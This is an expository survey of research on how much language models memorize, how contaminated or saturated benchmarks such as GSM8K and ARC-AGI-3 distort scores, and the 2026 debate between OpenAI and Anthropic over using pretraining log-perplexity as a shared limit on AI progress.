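Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used compression to put a number on a model's total capacity. They separate memorization from generalization with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the kind of text in question. The number of bits memorized from a passage *x* is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

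If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits. If it takes 230 bits with the trained model, that model has memorized none. Correctly completing "What is 2 to the power of 100?" does not count as memorization if the reference model can do the same arithmetic.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so each sequence takes 704. Because the tokens are random, a model can encode the sequences in fewer bits only by memorizing them. As they added sequences, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could memorize about 5,100 sequences. Estimates for 16 combinations of depth and width ranged from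 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter and averaged 3.51. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83.

Morris and colleagues then used deduplicated web text, with a model trained on much more of it as the reference. As the training set grew, memorization rose until the data filled the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to generalize. Test loss showed double descent, with the second descent starting when the data held more bits than the model could store. They suggest, but do not test directly, that a model without room to store each passage separately has to use what the passages have in common.

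The definitions gave conflicting results in these experiments too. In some cases Morris and colleagues could identify training passages by their loss with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, although the model could not reproduce any of them. They also fitted a formula that predicts this score from the model's capacity and the amount of training data. For two larger models, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, the formula worked well when it predicted a score of 0.55, but when it predicted 0.75, the actual scores were 0.66 and 0.71.

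Other studies have found different capacities. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They also cite an estimate that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li made using invented biographies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a pretrained model.

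| Study | What the models learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 2.86 to 3.94 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | about 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 1,560 or more random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 780 or fewer random facts | 0.72 to 1.80 |
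| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 |

All of these are lower bounds, because better training might store more. Basareh and colleagues object that earlier studies tuned and trained their models too little. For example, Morris and colleagues used a fixed number of training steps, so models trained on more sequences saw each one less often. Scoring may also explain some of the difference between their results, because Morris and colleagues count partly learned sequences, while Basareh and colleagues require every fact to be right.

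The result also depends on which parameters we count. In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, a model with about 321,000 parameters learned 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, which is 2.18 bits per parameter. But 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each person, place or relation. The rest of the network had only 4,617 parameters, or about 152 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues use this second count for their main result, that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the model, which holds only if the table grows along with the facts.

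The adapters' measured memorization depends heavily on the reference. A random sequence took 1,068 bits to encode with the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 840 after an adapter was trained. The reference was uniform guessing, which takes only 704 bits, so on the largest data set the measure put the adapter's memorization at zero. Ordinary text has no exact reference, and a reference model that has memorized the same passage would hide the memorization. Bits per parameter is also undefined for a nearest-neighbor classifier, so it cannot be a method-independent measure.

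Morris et al. and Cooper et al. disagree about what verbatim extraction shows. In the experiments on web text, models trained on enough data reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones, and Morris et al. concluded that all the successful extractions came from generalization. Cooper et al. reply that the unseen passages may have had near-copies in the training data, and that a negative result on one test is no evidence about other tests. Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement, since Morris et al. removed every duplicate, while Wikipedia entries and popular books exist in many copies.

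Capacity per parameter is also an average over all of a model's training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. One model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model will usually store almost nothing about a passage that appears once, but it can use far more of its capacity for text that appears many times, such as a bestselling novel or a widely copied set of test questions.

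## New, rewritten and unseen questions for language models

A model that was trained many times on a set of test questions may have memorized the answers. The usual check for this is the gap between training and test error, but outsiders can rarely compute it for a large language model. The training data contain trillions of tokens, developers often keep them secret, and most of the text does not consist of questions with right answers. Testers therefore write new questions or alter old ones and compare the scores, much as Recht and colleagues did with new photographs for ImageNet. They often interpret a drop in score as overfitting to the old test.

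### Fresh questions matched to an old test

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. By June 2024 the best models answered more than 95% of its test questions correctly. To test models on unseen problems, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from any language model.

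Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. A second person solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team selected a set from 2,108 drafts so that its answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with larger numbers.

They then checked that the two sets were equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, trained on text older than GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets, but these models are weak and solve few problems from either.

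The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. For a model near 80% on both sets, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points, so a 2-point drop in any single model means little, but an 8-point drop is too large to be chance.

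A slightly harder test could also produce this pattern because, as in the ImageNet illustration, it would lower strong models' scores less than weak models' scores. The human solvers' results are evidence against this explanation, and so is a comparison of models with similar GSM8K scores. Some of these models scored about the same on GSM1k while others scored much lower, but harder questions should have lowered all their scores by about the same amount.

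Memorized test questions explain only part of the overfitting. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test, since a model usually gives a high probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but this held for only about 65% of pairs of models (Kendall's tau was 0.29).

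The Llemma models are one exception. Their public training data include a few GSM8K problems, yet they showed almost no drop. Another exception, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, had one of the largest drops although it gave the test text a fairly low probability. During its training, a second model scored the steps of its solutions, and the researchers suspect that this feedback leaked the correct chains of reasoning. Developers can also overfit a benchmark by collecting training data that resemble it, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

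A model with a large drop may still have learned to solve problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of GSM1k, about as much as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. A steady score also doesn't show that the developer kept the benchmark out of the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The researchers lean toward thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

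### The same questions with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with an irrelevant remark. They tested 25 models from 2024, all now far behind the frontier. The table gives the accuracy of five of them.

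| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The drops in the third column are small compared with the noise, although they look like overfitting to the original wording. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 versions had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its original score was less than two standard deviations above the average. Mirzadeh and colleagues called most of the drops statistically significant because their test treated the original score as exact, but that score comes from only 100 questions and is noisy too. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under a test,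 proposed by critics, that allows for noise in both the original and the new scores.

The original score lay above the middle of the range for 21 of the 25 models, which would be very unlikely if the results were independent coin tosses. But the models all answered the same 100 questions, so if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, most models would do better on them whether or not they had seen them before. Several pairs of models have identical averages down to the decimal, which suggests copying errors in the published results.

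Scores stayed close to the original when only the names changed, and fell more when the numbers changed. A model that had memorized the answers would show this pattern, because new names don't change the answer, but so would a model that found the new arithmetic slightly harder. Arithmetic errors probably explain only a small part of the drop, since two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly and most answers had fewer than five digits.

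The extra clauses test how models handle harder questions. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which makes $31. A harder version lowers the rate again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes $18. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster and faster as they added clauses, and took this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. If Phi-3.5-mini needed four steps for an ordinary question, its 82% accuracy implies about 95% reliability per step, and two more such steps would have lowered its accuracy to 74%, but it fell to 45%. However, a step that involves a threshold or a discount may be harder than an average step, for people as well. A low score on harder questions shows that a model is weak at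 them, not that it overfitted the easier ones.

The irrelevant remarks caused the largest drops. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis. Several models did no better when first shown eight solved versions of the same question. This is good evidence that the models of 2024 were easy to distract, but weaker evidence of memorization, because a model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake.

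### Familiar and unfamiliar numbers

*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces Scylla, a benchmark of 20 tasks graded by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length *N* of a list. Finding the smallest number takes about *N* steps, whereas the travelling salesman problem can take about 2 to the power *N*. The lists are typically 4 to 16 numbers long at every level, so harder tasks don't also have longer questions.

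Since they couldn't inspect the training data, they asked each model to write at least 10,000 inputs for each task and treated these as familiar. Most of the numbers lay between 0 and 100. For the unfamiliar inputs they kept the list lengths but drew numbers up to 9,999 that the model had not produced. They tested each model on 256 inputs of each sort and combined its two accuracies into a generalization score:

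$$S = A_{\text{unfamiliar}} - \max(0,\ A_{\text{familiar}} - A_{\text{unfamiliar}})$$

A model with 90% accuracy on familiar inputs and 70% on unfamiliar ones scores 0.5. The score is negative when accuracy on familiar inputs is more than twice the accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

| Growth of the work | Example task | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Find the smallest number | 0.900 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
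| *N* to *N*² | Sort the numbers | 0.882 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| *N*² to *N*³ | Find three numbers with a given sum | −0.109 | 0.787 | 0.979 |
| *N*³ to *N*⁴ | Find four numbers with a given sum | −0.218 | 0.457 | 0.949 |
| 2 to the power *N* | Travelling salesman problem | −0.050 | 0.238 | 0.680 |

For most models, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was small on easy tasks, largest on tasks of medium difficulty and smaller again on the hardest tasks. The gap tended to peak on harder tasks for larger models. Qi and colleagues conclude that models rely most on memorization where the gap is largest.

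The peak could also appear if memorization mattered equally at every level of difficulty. Suppose unfamiliar numbers always lower a model's skill by one unit on the probit scale, which relates skill to accuracy. Its accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 97.7% on an easy task, from 69% to 31% on a middling one, and from 2.3% to 0.1% on a very hard one. The gap is widest in the middle because the same drop in skill changes accuracy less near 0% or 100%. Four-digit numbers are also harder to add than two-digit numbers, whether or not they are familiar. Comparing numbers of equal length, some common in the model's own lists and some absent from them, would remove this second problem.

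Like the generalization gap, the score can also penalize a model for doing better on familiar inputs. If two models both get 70% of unfamiliar inputs right, but the first gets 70% of familiar inputs right and the second gets 90%, the first scores 0.7 and the second 0.5. Each model's test also comes from its own lists, so different models are scored on somewhat different tests.

### Which controls separate the explanations

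A lower score on a changed test can have several causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause of the drop | Check |
|---|---|
| The new questions are harder | See whether people, or capable models with no access to the old test, also do worse |
| Chance | Use more questions, and allow for noise in both scores |
| The model memorized the old questions | Train it with and without them, or search its training data |
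| The developer tuned the model to the old test | Compare models with the same old score and different developers |

Training with and without the questions is the most direct check, but it is practical only for small models. The GSM1k study came closest to a full set of checks, using human solvers, many models and some public training data.

A score that stays the same needs checking too. A model that had learned a separate method for each of the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates would do well on all 50 versions without a drop but might fail on a question from a new template. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause. The model then did slightly better on new problems of that kind but worse on problems with two added clauses.

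The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the visual-puzzle contest with the 100 hidden tasks, suspects that something similar happened to its own tests on a much larger scale. In its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to another grid. The official scores come from hidden puzzles, so nobody can memorize the answers. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions with a program, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. Eventually almost any hidden puzzle resembles one the model has practiced.

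*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives one piece of evidence for this. While solving a puzzle presented as a grid of numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the colors in the public puzzles, but the prompt contained neither the color code nor the name of the benchmark. This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, but not how many points it gained as a result or whether Google had deliberately targeted the test.

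### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

New benchmarks "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. For 60 text benchmarks, they divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by an estimate of its standard error. The saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, where *R* is this ratio. The index is 1 for a tie and near 0 when the models are clearly different. It was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

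Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions are hidden, and they advise against relying on private tests alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference. Saturation is also distinct from overfitting. Five models may tie because they have all mastered the task, and hiding the questions would not prevent that. The result therefore leaves open how well hidden questions protect a test from memorization.

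Older benchmarks were more often saturated: 55% of those over five years old were at 0.7 or more, compared with 43% of those under two years old, though the trend in age was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula.

The formula also treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions. The formula counts these as 100 questions and gives an index of 0.41. With all 10,000 counted, the index is practically zero, and the models are easy to tell apart. When Akhtar and colleagues used the true number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little.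 The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, proposed a different kind of measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to generalization, because a developer can reach any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. His measure is how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills, adjusted for how far the new tasks are from the old ones. If two people with the same knowledge of cards reach the same level at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first has generalized better. The formal version draws on the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every input, so it has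 mainly guided the design of tests.

One difficulty is how to count prior knowledge. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that comparing two systems requires weighing the structure they start with against their experience, and that a system with no useful structure can't be expected to learn as fast as one that has some. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether the text a language model was trained on counts as prior knowledge or as practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of it.

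The ARC benchmarks avoid this weighing by relying only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block each other. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them hidden. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones.

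The score counts moves. If a strong but typical human player needs *h* moves to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI gets

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. Taking twice as many moves gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more. Because each game has its own human baseline, a score of 100% has the same meaning in an easy game as in a hard one. Of the measures in this section, this one comes closest to meeting the fourth requirement for a common measure, that values be comparable across data sets. It works only for systems that can play, however, and it measures practice within the game but not the practice that came before it.

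In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. Scores this low can still reflect some success, since an AI that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, with four times as many moves as a person, would score 0.4%.

The foundation also showed that a high score on the public games proves little. It released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying the moves of human players. In another test, researchers studied three of the public games and then wrote supporting software, called a harness. With the harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, which suited one game but not the other.

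### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

By late 2026, models could finish ARC-AGI-3, but their scores depended on the software around them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI objected that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that using one setup for everyone keeps the comparison fair.

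ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model in two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
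| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were the same throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement used the 99.9% figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize now publishes both scores as separate measures, one of models under identical conditions and the other of a model with the tools its maker built for it. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only on the adapted setup.

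These results are strong evidence of generalization to unfamiliar games. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by blind trial and error. It also wrote compact notes on each game's rules in its own shorthand. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not proof of human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

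The scores don't show how much the models had practiced on similar games. The format had been public for months before these models came out, and developers could have trained them on large numbers of imitations, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. Its official scores are meant for systems without special preparation, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Special preparation can clearly raise scores a lot. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the year's separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, where entrants build systems for the benchmark. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

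## Text-prediction loss as a yardstick across AI developers

Benchmarks like ARC-AGI-3 can go from almost entirely unsolved to nearly solved within a year, and their scores depend on preparation that outsiders can't inspect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to compare their models by a simpler measure, how well a model predicts the next piece of an unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the proposal on November 22 and published OpenAI's values, which developers normally keep secret. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's values in reply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the number "an excellent research tool" but gives three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

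Pachocki wanted a number on which developers could base an agreement to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that many researchers that week wanted the leading developers to slow down together, which is hard to arrange without a way to measure how fast they are moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, probably because AI was doing more of it. An Anthropic mathematician had then proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model.

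### Computing log-perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate." If a model given the first three words assigns a probability of 0.5 to "chocolate" as the next token, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. Log-perplexity, also called log loss, is the average of this loss over every token in a held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, so a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss at each token.

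OpenAI computed text-prediction loss for 13 models on one fixed set of code from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The table follows the summary of Pachocki's post in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
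| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | under 0.8 | under 2.2 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can name in advance |

### Pachocki's argument

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. This amounts to learning to compress the text. Pachocki thinks the techniques developers apply afterwards mostly make use of abilities that pretraining has already created. If so, progress in prediction is the thing to track, even when AI systems do much of the development work themselves.

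Log-perplexity also has practical advantages. It is defined for any program that gives a probability to each next token, including a simple table of which word tends to follow which, and rescaling the weights doesn't change it. It is not defined for models that never predict text, such as the mango classifier, and it is awkward for models that write many tokens at once. Developers can measure it before a model's later training, which may be where the risks arise. Models soon reach the maximum score on a benchmark, but OpenAI has used the same log-perplexity scale since GPT-3.5.

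Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. A second limit would follow.

The case for using loss as a yardstick depends on new abilities appearing as loss falls. Pachocki's most vivid evidence is that after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027. But OpenAI's models got better at nearly everything between 2022 and 2026, so their release dates would track their abilities about as well as loss does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected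 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss value, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Controlled comparisons are better evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained transformers of different sizes on different amounts of data and compared the ones that reached the same pretraining loss. These models performed about equally well on later tasks, so within one family loss predicted performance better than size did. However, the models all used the same tokenizer and text source, and these differ between developers.

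Loss also has a floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.30, the fall removed only about a quarter. Near the floor, a small improvement in loss could correspond to a large gain in ability.

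### Why the gap between training and test loss disappears

Most measures of overfitting compare performance on training data with performance on new data, but this comparison is not very informative for a large language model, which sees most of its training text only once. The training program computes the loss on each batch of text before using that batch to update the weights, so the batch is as new to the model as any held-out text, unless it contains copies of something earlier. The training curve is therefore a running held-out test, and it nearly matches the loss on held-out text from the same source.

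We could instead compute the finished model's loss on every old training batch. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) does this and finds that the loss depends on when in training the model saw the batch. In one experiment, the researchers retrained models with the same high-quality data placed in a different tenth of the run each time. Held-out loss was best when the data went where the finished model's loss on old batches had been lowest.

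Even this second kind of gap has to be small on average. The 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier has room for only about 0.002 bits per training token, so memorization could lower its average training loss by only about 0.001 nats.

The gap can still be large if the held-out text comes from a different source. It may even be negative if a model trains mostly on web pages and the test set is code, and the gap then mostly reflects which kind of text is easier to predict.

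So the held-out loss itself is the useful measure for these models, but it is hard to make losses comparable between companies.

### Tokens and bytes

The loss values published for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't be used to judge which company's models predict text better. Each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Kaplan notes according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, which would be far worse if the values were comparable.

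Loss per token is hard to compare across developers partly because they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. When a tokenizer cuts the same text into smaller pieces, each token contains less information.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 1.0 nats | 1.2 nats |
| Loss on the whole text | 250 nats | 240 nats |
| Loss per byte | 0.250 nats | 0.240 nats |

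Model B predicts the text better, with a total loss 10 nats lower, but its loss per token is higher. A limit of 1.1 nats per token would stop Model A and allow Model B. On the day of Pachocki's post, Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that nobody had proposed a specific formula and that adjusting for this difference was easy.

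Dividing total loss by bytes instead of tokens is enough to adjust for different tokenizers. The adjustment may matter even within OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o used different tokenizers, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports a concern that the published values may not correct for the change. GPT-4 is at about 0.91 and GPT-4o at 0.904, which looks like almost no improvement. But if the newer tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, an equal loss per token would mean a 5% lower loss per byte. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* normalized a set of models for tokenizer differences and found that Llama Scout did substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

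### The choice of test text

Loss per byte doesn't make two models comparable if their developers test on different text. A loss of 0.24 per byte is much harder to reach on poetry than on repetitive code.

Even when developers test their models on the same text, the mix of content in that text can determine which model has the lower loss. Suppose two models use the same tokenizer. Model A has a loss of 0.7 on code and 1.9 on web pages, and model B has 0.9 and 1.7. If the test is half code and half web pages, both score 1.3. If it is 80% code, A does better, with 0.94 to B's 1.06. If it is 80% web pages, B does better, with 1.54 to A's 1.66.

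Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, tried to deal with this well before Pachocki's proposal. They objected that researchers usually report perplexity on a single block of held-out data, which hides the variety of language in it. Their benchmark measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains of English and code. This shows where a model is strong, but anyone who wants a single score has to choose how to weight the domains.

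Losses from different developers would be easier to compare if a loss on one developer's text could be converted into a loss on another's. *Accuracy on the Line* found such conversions for image classifiers. For language models, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the relationship between losses on two data sets depends mainly on the pretraining data and the tokenizer, and much less on model size and training settings. Because developers use different data and tokenizers, a conversion that works for OpenAI's models may not work for Anthropic's.

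The philosopher Toby Ord made a related criticism of OpenAI's curve, which uses only code. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Raschka, who welcomes the figures, also expects some gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include. The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and Hoeffding's inequality gives no margin of error for a loss without an upper limit.

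Vladimir Ivanov tested the criticism on models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post of November 30, 2026. He measured their loss on mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture hardly changed his main result, though single data sets agreed less well. This makes a serious distortion less likely, but it can't rule one out for OpenAI's models, because outsiders don't know OpenAI's training mixture.

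In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a single data set for testing every developer's models. The data set would have to stay secret, or the next generation of models would train on it.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The first drawback Kaplan raises is that text-prediction loss doesn't measure the effects of training after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can greatly improve a model's reasoning while hardly changing the loss. 机器之心 reports the figures behind Kaplan's argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

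| Model | Pretraining loss, developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a low loss usually guarantees some minimum ability but sets no maximum.

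GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither had large-scale training in reasoning, so the table does not show that pretraining is unimportant. Loss seems to track scores reasonably well when models' later training is similar. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same loss, so loss would have shown almost none of OpenAI's progress over the nearly three years between them.

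Ivanov's post tries to estimate how fast models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula predicts each model's score on the public Epoch index from its release date and the tokenizer-adjusted log-perplexity of its pretrained base. The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed log-perplexity, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in prediction.

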